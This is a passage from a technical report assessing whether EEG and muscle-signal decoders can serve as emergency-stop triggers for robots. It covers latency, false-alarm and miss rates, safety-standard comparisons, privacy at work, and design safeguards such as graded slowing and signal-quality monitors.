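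Seven people used the system, and neither decoder was trained on their data. Baxter's first choice was correct in 69.5% of trials, and after the supervisors' corrections it reached the right target in 97.3%. The second figure is for the whole system and depended heavily on the gestures, because Baxter could not find the right target from an ErrP alone. The researchers reported that the brain decoder performed worse than the muscle decoder.

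The gesture decoder also made errors, recognising 85.2% of gestures to the right but only 65.8% of those to the left during the robot task. Most misses occurred when someone made several gestures in quick succession. The decoder seldom detected a gesture that nobody had made, with 17 such cases in about five hours. A supervisor could repeat a missed gesture, but a missed emergency stop might leave no time for a second attempt.

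Gestures were also slow to register. The wrist movements lasted about 0.8 seconds, and the decoder recognised them about 1.1 seconds after they began. It analysed 1.2-second windows and usually recognised a gesture only once the whole movement was near the middle of the window. This helped it tell left from right, which a stop does not require. A stop could use a simpler test, such as whether the forearm has been tense for a tenth of a second. But gripping a tool would also trigger the stop, so the designer would need to use a muscle that the task leaves relaxed.

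The ErrP needs no effort from the supervisor but carries little information, so the system uses it only to pause the robot. The gesture takes more effort but specifies what Baxter should do next. Trials with both signals took 8.2 seconds longer on average than trials without any intervention. This delay is acceptable for drilling a hole in the right place, especially when a wrong hole could ruin the part.

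### Is the brain faster than the hand?

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues suggested that people might one day tell factory robots to stop "instantaneously" without pushing a button. Brain signals begin before a hand movement, but the decoder has to wait for enough of the signal to recognise it. The competition data allow a direct comparison between decoder and hand, because the participants squeezed a ball in response to the same kind of error that the winning decoder was built to detect.

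They squeezed it a median of 0.72 seconds after the error. The individual medians ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 seconds and averaged 0.75. The winning decoder's score typically crossed its threshold about 0.75 seconds after the error, and the calculation took another 0.02 seconds. The 2017 decoder needed up to 0.83 seconds in its own task. The table shows how far a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel before each of these signals reached the stop channel.

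| Trigger | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing a ball already in the hand | 0.72 s | 1.08 m |
| Winning decoder of the 2023 competition | 0.77 s | 1.16 m |
| The 2017 decoder | 0.83 s | 1.25 m |
| Button on a transmitter kept in a pocket (assumed) | 2 s | 3.00 m |

Squeezing the ball by hand was also far more reliable. Participants missed only nine of 480 errors, a detection rate of 98%, compared with 60% for the winning decoder. They squeezed the ball five times when there was no error. These results give no reason to prefer an EEG cap for someone who can keep a thumb on a switch.

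The comparison is limited because Baxter's observers saw a wrong choice, whereas the people wearing the brace felt a jolt in their arm, and the brain may process the two at different speeds. The participants with the ball also knew that errors were coming and had nothing else to do with that hand. If an operator needed an extra half second to put down a workpiece and reach for a button, they would respond in about 1.2 seconds, and the decoder would be more than 0.4 seconds faster whenever it detected the error.

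The braking studies give biosignals an advantage because they compare the decoder with a foot that still has to move to another pedal. The decoder also detects a movement already under way, which produces a clear muscle signal. Someone watching a robot make a mistake may not move at all, so the decoder has to rely on the much weaker ErrP.

Future decoders could be somewhat faster. In the experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, the main positive peak came about 0.33 seconds after the error, so a decoder that detected the error just after this peak might respond in roughly 0.4 seconds. That would be about 0.3 seconds faster than the squeezed ball and would shorten the stopping distance by 48 centimetres at 1.5 m/s. But the decoder would have only half as much signal to use, and current decoders already miss many errors with the full 0.8 seconds.

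## How often a biosignal trigger fails, and what each failure costs

Even if a decoder has a small error rate, nearly all the stops it triggers can be false alarms, because it makes thousands of decisions an hour and real emergencies are rare. Misses are much less frequent, but each one leaves someone unprotected in an emergency.

### From percentages to stops per hour

Lopes-Dias and colleagues continuously decoded the EEG of people steering a robotic arm. They divided the error-free trials into one-second intervals and counted those with at least one false detection. The share ranged from 2.3% to 36.6% across participants. In continuous use, these rates would give about 83 to 1,318 false alarms an hour.

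This conversion assumes that rates measured in two-second trials hold for hours and that the robot resumes immediately after each false alarm. If the stop latches, the robot has to wait for a reset each time, which limits the number of stops but reduces working time. The table assumes that each reset takes 30 seconds.

| Participant | False alarms per hour of movement | Average time from restart to next false alarm | Stops per hour, with resets | Share of time the robot works |
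|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 83 | 43.5 s | 49 | 59% |
| Median of all 16 | 558 | 6.5 s | 99 | 18% |
| Highest rate | 1,318 | 2.7 s | 110 | 8% |

The person with the lowest rate had only four affected intervals out of 174, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 210 an hour.

The researchers also tuned the decoder for a task with frequent errors. For each person, they chose the threshold that maximized the share of errors detected multiplied by the share of correct trials left alone. A stop for rare emergencies would need a stricter threshold, so it would miss more of them.

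### Why nearly every stop would be false

Suppose a robot moves throughout an eight-hour shift, one real emergency occurs per shift, and the decoder detects 70% of emergencies. That detection rate matches the average for 15 able-bodied people in an earlier experiment by Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*. The share of stops that are genuine is

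*dE* / (*dE* + *F*),

where *d* is the detection rate, *E* the number of emergencies per shift and *F* the number of false alarms per shift. At the lowest rate in the table, *F* is 83 × 8 = 664, so the share is 0.7 / 664.7, or about one stop in 950. At the median rate it is one in 6,400, and at the highest one in 15,000.

Laboratory results look much better because experimenters make errors common. In the 2019 experiment, 30% of the trials contained an error, and the decoder raised no alarm in 86.8% of the correct trials. In 100 such trials, it would detect 21 errors and raise about nine false alarms, so roughly 70% of its stops would be genuine. If only one trial in 1,000 contained an error, the same decoder would raise about 132 false alarms per 1,000 trials and have a 70% chance of detecting the one error, so about one stop in 190 would be genuine.

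*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies. In most of them, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials, and average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. With mistakes that frequent, a program that never reported one would be right in 65% to 80% of trials, so accuracy alone gives little indication of how well a stop triggered by these signals would work.

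For half the stops to be genuine, the decoder could raise no more than 0.7 false alarms per shift, or about one every 11 hours. The decoder in the 2020 experiment analysed a new window every 18 milliseconds, or 200,000 an hour, so to meet that limit it could raise no more than one false alarm in about 2.3 million windows.

### What the competition winner's 1.7% measures

The 1.7% false-alarm rate in *Advancing passive BCIs* is a share of arm movements (two out of 120), so it can't be compared directly with the 2.3% above, which is a share of seconds. The judges also ignored any detections between movements, when a working robot's stop would still be active.

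The team estimated that two movements took about seven seconds, so 120 movements last about seven minutes. Two false alarms in that time is about 17 an hour, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 60.

At 17 false alarms an hour and the decoder's live detection rate of 60%, about one stop in 230 would be genuine. This is better than one in 950, but the decoder was trained on the same person who took the test. The team had also set a strict threshold, accepting more misses to avoid false alarms.

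EEG can give far fewer false alarms when the event lasts longer and a specialist has time to judge it. In *Detection of seizure patterns with multichannel amplitude-integrated EEG*, three neurophysiologists looked for seizures in compressed displays of 30 intensive-care recordings. They marked a median of two to four false seizures per 24 hours and missed about 19% of the real ones. Even four a day is about 500 times fewer than 83 an hour. But a robot's stop has to act within a second, based on a brain response that lasts a fraction of a second.

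### What a needless stop costs

On a wheeled robot, a false alarm may cost only time. It costs more when reaching or holding the safe state is itself risky.

If a humanoid sits down before it loses power, and one descent in 1,000 ends in a fall, then even the lowest false-alarm rate, with 664 false alarms per shift, would cause about 0.66 falls per shift. False alarms would make the robot fall almost as often as the trigger detected a real emergency.

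A false alarm could stop a care robot halfway through a lift and leave the patient hanging. If the lift takes a minute and 2.3% of seconds contain a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.977⁶⁰, or about 75%, so a carer would have to rescue the patient in three lifts out of four. A driverless car that monitored its passenger's EEG and had the same false alarm rate would stop about every 43 seconds, blocking its lane and risking a collision from behind.

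People also stop trusting a device that is usually wrong. Lopes-Dias and colleagues hid false detections from participants, partly because they expected people with many of them to lose interest or disregard the feedback. They warned that these participants might stop finding the errors meaningful, which could change the ErrP itself. If so, false alarms would also cause misses, but the experiment could not test this because participants saw no false alarms.

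Hospitals provide stronger evidence of alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to frequent alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical intervention. Its database contained 80 deaths in alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Fatigue did not cause all of these deaths, since some alarms were switched off or badly set. However, staff often silence alarms because there are too many.

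Factory workers bypass safety devices that get in their way. A 2006 study by Germany's accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least temporarily. An EEG trigger is easier to bypass because the operator can take off the cap. If the robot won't run without a signal, someone may try to fake one.

### Why a trigger misses an emergency

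Some people produce no usable signal. Four of the eight participants with a spinal cord injury had no clear error-related potential (ErrP). On average, 24% of their one-second intervals contained a false detection, compared with 13% for the other four. A designer therefore cannot assume that a person with many misses will have few needless stops.

The selection of participants may also hide difficulties. Lopes-Dias and colleagues excluded people on ventilators and people with major spasms because both could interfere with the EEG, but some of those people would have good reason to want a hands-free stop.

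A supervisor who isn't watching the robot produces no ErrP, and even one who is watching may respond only weakly. In an experiment by Achanccaray and colleagues, people did mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm, and their response to unexpected stops was weaker when the arithmetic was harder.

Boredom had a similar effect. In another experiment in the review, people guided a robot through a large virtual maze, where it took a wrong direction in 30% of trials. Some participants became bored in the second half, and their ErrPs shrank. A supervisor who watches a reliable robot for eight hours will see far fewer errors and may well be more bored.

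The brain signal and the position of the cap also change between sessions, which probably contributed to the fall in the competition winner's detection rate from 93.5% to 60% over three months. In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, Kim and Parker Jones (2025) found a similar problem with a different signal. They tested four decoders on recordings of nine people who imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue. Accuracy was 51% to 59% on the recordings used to check the decoders during development, but 27% to 46% on the final test recordings, where guessing would give 25%.

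The decoders' confidence stayed high despite these errors. One was right in only 30% of the test trials, yet its average confidence was 73%. A designer therefore cannot rely on a decoder's confidence to tell when it needs retraining. Kim and Parker Jones added a monitor that halted the robot when the signal or the planned action looked unsafe, but it intervened in 52% to 71% of trials. That may prevent wrong movements, but the robot then seldom completes its task.

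The signal from a loose electrode can look like that of a person who has noticed no error. It may be flat or contain hum from nearby mains wiring at 50 or 60 hertz. The decoder in the 2020 experiment kept only frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz, so its filter would remove most of the hum and, with it, most of the evidence of a fault. With no ErrP in the signal, the decoder would keep reporting "no error".

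A loose electrode can keep a biosignal trigger from stopping the robot, whereas a broken wire in a well-designed button circuit stops it. Electrode contact can deteriorate during a shift as the gel dries or a helmet pushes the cap aside. Kueper and colleagues checked the electrical contact of all 64 electrodes before and after every run. A biosignal stop would also need these checks during work, since an electrode could come loose a minute after the morning test.

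### How panic and movement hide the signal

An emergency makes people flinch, shout and clench their teeth, so the recording may be at its worst just when someone needs the stop.

Kueper and colleagues discarded four recordings from calm volunteers because of noise from actions such as clenching their teeth or moving their heads. They could record replacements, but an operator whose signal is noisy during an accident cannot record it again.

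The competition's winning team warned that its noise filter could add to the misses because it discards noisy windows. The team measured how widely the signal swung after each error in the training data, then set the filter's limit at the average plus one standard deviation. If the swings followed a bell curve, about 16% of these error recordings would exceed the limit, even though the people recorded were standing still. The share would probably be much higher for someone jumping out of a robot's way.

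Staged emergencies only partly address this concern. Achanccaray and colleagues point out that the participants in the experiment by Buerkle's team had no experience working with robots. Experienced operators may react differently. Researchers also cannot ethically test a decoder on people who believe a robot is about to crush them.

### Why a miss rate is not a performance level

A performance level is based on failures per hour, whereas a miss rate is a share of emergencies and has no unit of time. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how often emergencies happen:

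missed emergencies per hour = emergencies per hour × miss rate.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. The table uses the same decoder throughout, with a miss rate of 30%.

| One emergency every | Missed emergencies per hour | Performance level with the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.8 × 10⁻² | None |
| Month | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| Year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | a |
| 10 years | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
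| 100 years | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | d |

The decoder appears to rise from no level to level d, even though it fails to stop the robot in three out of ten emergencies in every row. A manufacturer could therefore make a poor trigger look excellent by assuming that people will very rarely need it.

The equipment's figure is more informative when converted into failures per emergency. Suppose a stop circuit has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit of level d, and a technician tests it once a year. A fault that occurs at a random time lasts half a year on average before the test reveals it. The chance that the circuit is faulty when someone presses the button is therefore about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.4%. The decoder's 30% is nearly 70 times as high.

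IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades rarely used safety functions by their probability of failure on demand. Its lowest grade requires a function to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. A decoder that misses 30% of emergencies would not qualify, nor would the competition winner, which misses 40%.

The decoder is less reliable than even this comparison suggests. An average miss rate of 30% might combine one user whose emergencies are nearly all detected with another who has no usable ErrP and is almost never protected. A technician can also find and repair a welded relay, whereas a decoder can miss an emergency when every component is working as designed.

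### Deliberate interference with a decoder

An attacker could also cause false alarms to halt the robot, or suppress genuine detections so that it keeps moving. False alarms are easier to notice, because a suppressed detection looks the same as a period without emergencies.

An attacker may not need access to the robot. Electrical noise near the cap could swamp the brain signal, and a decoder that discards noisy windows would then output nothing. Sudden sounds or flashes could startle the wearer and perhaps cause false alarms. A headset that sends its data by radio is also vulnerable to jamming and forged messages, like any radio stop.

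Learned decoders are also vulnerable to small changes in their input, which can produce large changes in their output. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2021), Zhang, Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker could make brain-controlled spelling systems produce text of the attacker's choosing by adding patterns to the EEG so slight that the signals looked almost the same. An attacker could also tamper with the training data or raise the detection threshold, which might go unnoticed until an emergency.

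These attacks are harder on a real scalp than on a stored recording, because the person moves and the signal varies. There is little reason to expect them in an ordinary warehouse, where an attacker could more easily pull out a cable. But a decoder that passes tests with accidental noise may still fail under attack. Kim and Parker Jones, for example, explicitly left attacks outside the scope of their monitor.

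### Privacy and consent at work

A stop button records only that someone pressed it, while an EEG cap records much more than the stop needs, including signs of drowsiness, mental workload and sometimes epilepsy. Achanccaray and colleagues list stress, workload and fatigue as states a robot system could usefully consider, and they mention performance monitoring as a source of psychological pressure on workers. An employer who installed the cap for safety could later use the same data to rank employees by attention.

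The ErrP may reveal something about a person's health. Studies cited by Lopes-Dias and colleagues link it to depression and anxiety, and the researchers wrote that a psychiatric evaluation and details of medication would have helped them interpret their results. A factory trying to learn why the trigger failed for one operator might ask for the same information. A worker who merely failed the suitability test could face awkward questions or lose their job.

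Employees are less free to refuse monitoring than laboratory volunteers. Kueper and colleagues told their volunteers that they could stop at any time without consequences, but an employee who refuses to wear the cap may lose a shift or a promotion. European data protection authorities therefore doubt that employees can usually consent freely. An employer in the European Union (EU) would normally need another legal basis for using the data, with extra conditions if the data reveal anything about health. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A stress-triggered stop might fall within that exception, but reusing its data to assess a worker's mood would not.

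Triggering a stop requires very little stored data. The competition winner's decoder used only the latest 0.9 seconds of EEG, so a headset could analyse the signal locally and delete it almost immediately. A full eight-hour recording would be 32,000 times as long as that window. The employer needs to know when the robot stopped, but seldom needs the operator's EEG from the rest of the day.

However, deleting everything would make it hard to find out whether a miss happened because the electrode was loose, the decoder failed or the person had not noticed the danger. The headset could keep a few seconds of data around each stop or reported accident, controlled by someone other than the worker's manager. Even that recording could be used to blame the operator for not paying attention, so the rules for its use should be agreed with workers before anyone wears the headset. Workers who decline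 to wear it should be able to do the same job with an ordinary stop button, which would also be more reliable for most of them.

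## Adding a biosignal trigger without making the robot less safe

A decoder that misses three emergencies in ten cannot serve as an emergency stop, but it could still make a robot safer as an extra precaution. Its effect on safety depends on what the designer lets the signal change, when the decoder runs and how the robot responds when the signal is lost.

### What the signal may change

The biosignal may only make the robot more cautious, never less. On the severity ladder described earlier, the decoder can raise the current level, but only a person at the robot can lower it. If a "no error" reading could cancel a stop from the laser scanner, a decoder that misses 30% of emergencies would restart the robot in about 30% of the emergencies the scanner had caught. It would restart the robot almost every time the person had not noticed the danger.

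The signal should also never replace the stop button. In *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (2026), participants used motor imagery to start and stop an exoskeleton, imagining a movement so that a decoder could recognise its pattern in their EEG. Once the exoskeleton was moving, they succeeded in 66% of their attempts to stop it in one session and 63% in the next. In about a fifth of the attempts, the decoder reached no decision before time ran out.

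Adding an EEG cap to a robot that already has a stop button can do harm if operators come to rely on the cap. Suppose an operator presses the button in time in 90 of 100 emergencies. In five of the other ten, they notice the danger but cannot reach the button, and in five they notice nothing. A decoder that detects 60% of the errors people notice would catch three of the ten, leaving seven unstopped. But if the operator trusts the cap and presses the button in only 80 emergencies, there are 15 that they notice but don't stop themselves. The decoder would miss six of those, and nobody would notice the other five, so 11 emergencies would go unstopped, compared with ten without the cap.

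This kind of reliance is a known problem in cars. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance systems, points out that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better.

The robot should slow down on weak evidence and stop on stronger evidence. In *Cognitive Work Protection*, Neu, Kirchner and colleagues propose a graded response of this kind for factories, with the robot slowing as the worker's EEG shows more stress. A gradual response suits EEG data, which they describe as highly uncertain. Their system would send the signals by radio to a central platform for analysis, which is acceptable for adjusting a robot's speed but would add delay and points of failure to a stop.

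A robot that slows down also loses much less working time to false alarms than one that stops. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the previous section, 83 an hour, a robot that needed a 30-second reset after each alarm would work 59% of the time. If each alarm instead halved the robot's speed for three seconds, the robot would lose 1.5 seconds of work per alarm, or about 3.5% of the hour.

If the danger is real, the slower robot can also stop in a shorter distance. In the earlier example of a person pressing the button, halving the speed from 1.5 m/s reduces that distance from 1.8 to 0.8 metres.

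Stopping could then require a second signal that fails for different reasons. For example, the robot might slow after a possible ErrP and stop if the operator's forearm also tenses, or if a scanner detects someone closer than usual. If the designer has set either of these second signals to stop the robot by itself, it should still do so, because adding the EEG would otherwise weaken a stop that already worked.

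### When the signal disappears

A decoder that triggers a stop needs a "no usable signal" output in addition to "error" and "no error", because the signal from a loose electrode can look like the signal from a calm operator.

When the signal is lost, the robot should alert the operator and slow to a speed at which the button alone gives enough protection. Stopping at every dropout would be simpler, but an operator whose robot stops whenever a helmet nudges the cap will soon find a way to bypass the stop. Ignoring the dropout is worse, because the operator may think the cap is still working.

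Some signals are strong and clean but still unlike anything in the training data. A decoder with only two classes will assign the signal from a sneeze to one of them. *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) handles this in two stages. The first separates rest from mental activity, and the second rejects activity that matches none of the patterns the decoder was trained on. A stop trigger could also treat a rejected window as an unusable signal.

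If the signal becomes noisy just after the robot moves suddenly, the operator may have flinched. The decoder should then slow the robot rather than discard the noisy window as the competition winner's decoder did.

### When to look for an error

The decoder should look for an error only when the robot has just done something that could be wrong, such as choosing an object or changing direction. *Feel Your Reach*, an overview of a project on controlling an artificial arm with EEG, reports that early research on ErrPs worked this way and that continuous detection came later.

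If a robot makes 60 such choices an hour and the decoder analyses one second of EEG after each, false detections in 2.3% of those seconds would cause about 1.4 false alarms an hour. Analysing the EEG continuously would cause about 83.

The robot's sensors should open this window, as the switch under Baxter's arm did. If the task planner opened it, an arm that moved without a command would never trigger the decoder. A sensor that registers any sudden acceleration would open the window in that case.

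If the decoder can trigger a stop only during a window opened by the robot's actions, it will miss dangers that begin while the robot is moving normally. For example, no window opens when a child runs in front of a robot that is driving straight ahead. Scanners are better suited to detecting that danger, but a person may be the only one who can tell that the robot has picked up the wrong bottle.

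### Requiring two detections in a row

Another way to reduce false alarms is to stop the robot only after two detections in consecutive seconds. The table shows what the effect would be if each detection were independent of the last, using the false-alarm rate of 2.3% per second and a detection rate of 70%.

| | One detection | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | 0.023 × 3,600 = 83 | 0.023² × 3,600 = 1.9 |
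| Emergencies detected | 70% | 0.7² = 49% |
| Extra travel at 1.5 m/s | None | 1.5 m |

The rule removes 98% of the false alarms, but the robot now misses half of all emergencies and travels another 1.5 metres before it brakes. With one emergency per eight-hour shift, about one stop in 32 would be a response to a real emergency, up from one in 950.

The real effect is likely to be worse in both respects. False detections come in runs because their causes last. An operator who clenches their jaw for three seconds can produce a false detection in each second. If one false detection follows another 30% of the time, instead of 2.3%, the robot will stop about 25 times an hour.

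The decoder that Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested already required two detections in a row, so the 2.3% was measured with such a rule in place. But consecutive windows started only 18 milliseconds apart and shared 96% of their data, so the second detection could add little new evidence.

Windows a full second apart would share no data, but the brain's response may be over before the second one begins. In the 2019 experiment, by about 0.8 seconds after an error, the average EEG no longer differed clearly from the average after a correct movement. If the second window contains only background activity, it will produce a detection about as often as a window with no emergency. The two-detection rule would then catch 0.7 × 0.023, or 1.6%, of emergencies instead of 49%.

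A continuing error might produce a second response, though a designer should not count on one. Some participants in that experiment had a later cluster of detections, but Lopes-Dias and colleagues could not tell whether these were new error responses or reactions to the robot moving again.

The rule also reduces detection most for users with weak signals. If the 70% is the average of one user at 95% and another at 45%, the rule would lower the stronger user's rate to 90% and the weaker user's to 20%, even if each user's detections were independent and the response lasted long enough.

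Repetition works better for a signal the person can sustain, such as a clenched fist. For an ErrP, it is safer to slow the robot at the first detection while the decoder waits for more evidence. If a robot moving at 1.5 m/s brakes to 0.5 m/s at the first detection, it travels 0.75 metres during the extra second and another 0.06 metres while stopping, for a total of 0.81 metres. Without the early braking, it would travel 2.06 metres.

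### Measured effects of combining decoders

In a 2026 study, Kueper and colleagues measured how well repetition and combined decoders work in practice. The decoders had to detect movements in EEG recordings of 14 healthy people who reached for a button whenever they chose. They analysed the latest second of data every 0.05 seconds. A detection counted as correct if it came between 0.75 seconds before the movement and 0.15 seconds after it.

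The researchers compared three decoders and all their combinations. To combine two, they multiplied the decoders' probabilities of a movement and reported a movement if the product exceeded 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). One probability could therefore be below 50% if the other was high enough. For example, 90% and 30% gave a product of 0.27, which was enough.

When the researchers tested the decoders on selected windows, each one had a median accuracy above 84%. In continuous use, the single decoders handled only 35% to 57.5% of movements correctly. The best single decoder, a small neural network called EEGNet, reached 50% when one window was enough for a detection. Combining it with a second decoder and requiring two windows in a row raised the median to 65%.

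Requiring more agreement did not always improve results. For pairs of decoders, requiring agreement across three windows gave worse results than requiring it across two. Combining all three decoders produced the fewest early detections but did not handle significantly more movements correctly than the best single decoder.

The two-window rule delayed a detection by only 0.05 seconds, or 7.5 centimetres of travel at 1.5 m/s. The rule probably helped because the brain activity before a movement lasted for two windows, which random peaks seldom did. An ErrP might also last that long, so a designer could try the same settings. But the study detected intended movements rather than errors, and even its best result was wrong in about a third of trials.

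### Checking whether the brain signal can be trusted

A separate monitor can check the signal before the robot acts on it. Kim and Parker Jones tested one such monitor, GUARDIAN, on recordings of imagined movements. In their design, a decoder uses EEG to choose one of four actions for the robot arm (grasp, release, move or rotate), and the monitor halts the robot if the choice looks unreliable. The EEG signal is used to command movement, so rejecting a command keeps the robot still.

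GUARDIAN makes three checks on the signal:

- *Uncertainty.* It calculates how evenly the decoder spreads its probabilities over the four actions, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all equally likely), and halts the robot at 0.75 or above.
- *Artefacts.* It measures activity between 20 and 45 hertz, where muscle signals are strong, and halts the robot if this is far above the person's normal level.
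- *Flickering decisions.* It counts how often the preferred action changes over the last ten decisions, which cover a tenth of a second. Three changes are enough to halt the robot.

It then checks the planned action itself, for instance whether the arm can reach the object.

Decoders are often overconfident, so GUARDIAN mixes their probabilities with an even split across all actions before measuring uncertainty. Suppose a decoder gives 70% to one action and 10% to each of the other three. Without mixing, the uncertainty would be 0.68 and the robot would not halt. If the decoder gets 80% of the weight and the even split gets 20%, the probabilities become 61% for the first action and 13% for each of the others. The uncertainty rises to 0.79, and the robot halts.

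Kim and Parker Jones report a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%, which is the share of trials in which the monitor either halted the robot when the decoder was wrong or let it act when the decoder was right. The decoders were wrong in most trials, so a monitor that always halted the robot would also score well.

| Decoder | Decoder's accuracy | Safety rate if the robot always halts | GUARDIAN's safety rate | Trials in which GUARDIAN halted the robot |
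|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 54% | 94.2% | 52.3% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 70% | 95.8% | 68.1% |
| Light CNN | 28% | 72% | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 73% | 97.0% | 71.2% |

GUARDIAN's figures of 94% to 97% are well above those of a robot that never moves, but they are not the share of the robot's actions that were right. With EEGNet, the reported rates imply that the robot would act in 477 of 1,000 trials and choose the wrong action in about 38 of those, or one in 13. Without the monitor, more than one in two actions would be wrong.

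The monitor's strong results are hard to explain. The RealIntent decoder did barely better than guessing, so most of its correct answers must have been luck, and checks for uncertainty, noise and flickering should not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. When Kim and Parker Jones used only a confidence threshold with this decoder, the best safety rate was 70.3%, the same as they report for halting in every trial. The check on the planned action could have caught some of the remaining errors, but it was the least common reason for halting.

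The published settings also conflict with the results. For the Riemannian decoder, the even split receives half the weight. Even if that decoder were completely certain of one action, the mixed probabilities would be 62.5% for that action and 12.5% for each of the other three, which gives an uncertainty of 0.77. The robot should therefore have halted in every trial, but the paper reports that it halted in 68.1% of them. Either the published settings or the published formula must differ from what the researchers used.

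The three checks are sensible and take less than a millisecond, so a designer could reasonably adopt them. An independent group needs to replicate the safety rates before designers rely on them, preferably with a robot and a live user. The test used only recordings, so nobody could react to a wrong movement, and it assumed that halting was always safe.

### Holding, assisting or committing

A robot can also combine the body signal with evidence from its own camera. *NeuroCommitSSM* (Sultan, Sangani and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistive-arm system that uses EEG, muscle signals from the user's arm and shoulder, and eye tracking. They recorded 32 adults doing five everyday actions, such as picking up a dropped bottle or switching on a fan.

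Four times a second, the system analyses a window containing the last two seconds of data and scores the person's readiness to act from 0 to 1. The score must stay above a threshold for several windows before it counts, and it stops counting only when it falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents the decision from switching rapidly on and off.

The robot *holds* still by default. In the intermediate state, *assist*, it helps to establish a feasible target. It *commits* to a movement only if the readiness signal persists, the camera has a stable view of the target and the arm can reach it without a collision. If the target or the path becomes unsuitable during the movement, the robot aborts.

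While people were resting, the system falsely committed in 0.75 of every 1,000 windows, or about 11 times an hour. The rate was this low because the system rarely committed at all, doing so in only about 30% of the trials in which people performed an action. One comparison model committed in 85% of those trials, but it also committed falsely about 93 times an hour during rest.

The system distinguished action from rest almost as well with muscle signals alone as with all three sensors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on action and on rest, was 95.0% with all three sensors, 94.2% with muscle signals alone, and 78.5% with EEG alone. The EEG cap therefore adds very little for people who can still tense a muscle.

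The system also handles missing sensors. It marks invalid readings, nearly ignores a sensor with almost no valid readings, and was trained on data with sensors removed. When only EEG was available, it made 0.29 false commits per 1,000 rest windows, while a model that simply joined the three signals made 100. The tradeoff was that the system committed in only 18% of trials.

In a test on a real robot arm, Sultan and colleagues replayed 42 recorded trials under four rules for starting a movement. The table gives their percentages as numbers of trials. The researchers counted each failure as zero seconds in their average time, so the last column gives an average recalculated from the successful trials only.

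| What the robot needed to start | False starts | Successes | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness signal only | 5 | 17 | 41.5 s |
| Camera check only | 42 | 18 | 45.3 s |
| Both, without the assist state | 3 | 31 | 45.8 s |
| Both, with the assist state | 1 | 41 | 47.4 s |

The body signal and the camera each failed often when used alone but worked well together. The full system took about six seconds longer per success than the readiness signal alone, a small delay given that it avoided most failures.

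Forty-two trials with one false start are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. The trials came from only two people, neither of whom was in the training data. The high success rate may not hold for new users, since the system committed in only about 30% of trials across the other 30 people. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that replaying recordings cannot replace tests with live users, and they have not yet tested people with motor impairments.

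The arm starts from a standstill, so it stays still if the system misses a signal. If a stop trigger misses a signal, the robot keeps moving. The designer can combine the same sources but cannot require them to agree as strictly, because a rule that responds only 30% of the time is frustrating for starting an arm but dangerous for stopping a robot in an emergency.

### Body signals that already stop machines

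Hospitals and car makers already use signals from the body to stop machines. In breathing-gated radiotherapy, a camera tracks a marker on the patient's chest or abdomen, and the machine delivers radiation only while the marker is within a set range, called the gating window. This helps spare healthy tissue around a tumour that moves with the patient's breathing.

UNECE rules require driver assistance systems in cars to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road, or both. If a driver appears disengaged, the system gives escalating warnings. If the driver still does not respond, the car activates a risk mitigation function, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* defines as an emergency function that steers the car to a safe stop.

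Both uses start with a signal that is easy to measure. A breath visibly moves the abdomen for several seconds, and a camera can detect closed eyes. Doctors also select patients for whom the signal works. According to *A review on the clinical implementation of respiratory-gated radiation therapy* (Saw, Brandner and colleagues, 2007), the patient has to breathe regularly throughout treatment, the tumour's movement has to follow the breathing, and the gating window has to be large enough. A designer should screen users for a clear ErrP in the same way.

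The car's signal is strong, but UNECE notes that current systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally focused on the road. An ErrP could in principle show whether a person has noticed something, which is harder to measure than where they are looking.

Each use also has a known response to failure. The radiation beam should be on only while the marker is inside the window, so the machine can keep the beam off when it loses the marker. The beam doesn't coast after it is switched off, and a needless pause usually delays treatment by only a few seconds.

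Delay still matters, because a radiotherapy beam that switches late can miss its target, as *Measurement of the temporal latency of a respiratory gating system* explains. If a tumour moves 10 millimetres in two seconds, it moves half a millimetre during a delay of 0.1 seconds. Even so, professional guidelines for gated treatment emphasise regular checks of the beam delay, according to *Efficient EPID‐based quality assurance of beam time delay for respiratory‐gated radiotherapy*. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 15 centimetres during the same delay.

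A car cannot simply switch itself off, so UNECE specifies the stop in more detail. On a motorway, cars that can suggest or start lane changes themselves must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane when it is safe. The assistance system must detect a blocked sensor, inform the driver and withdraw its help gradually where that is safe. The driver can override it at any time.

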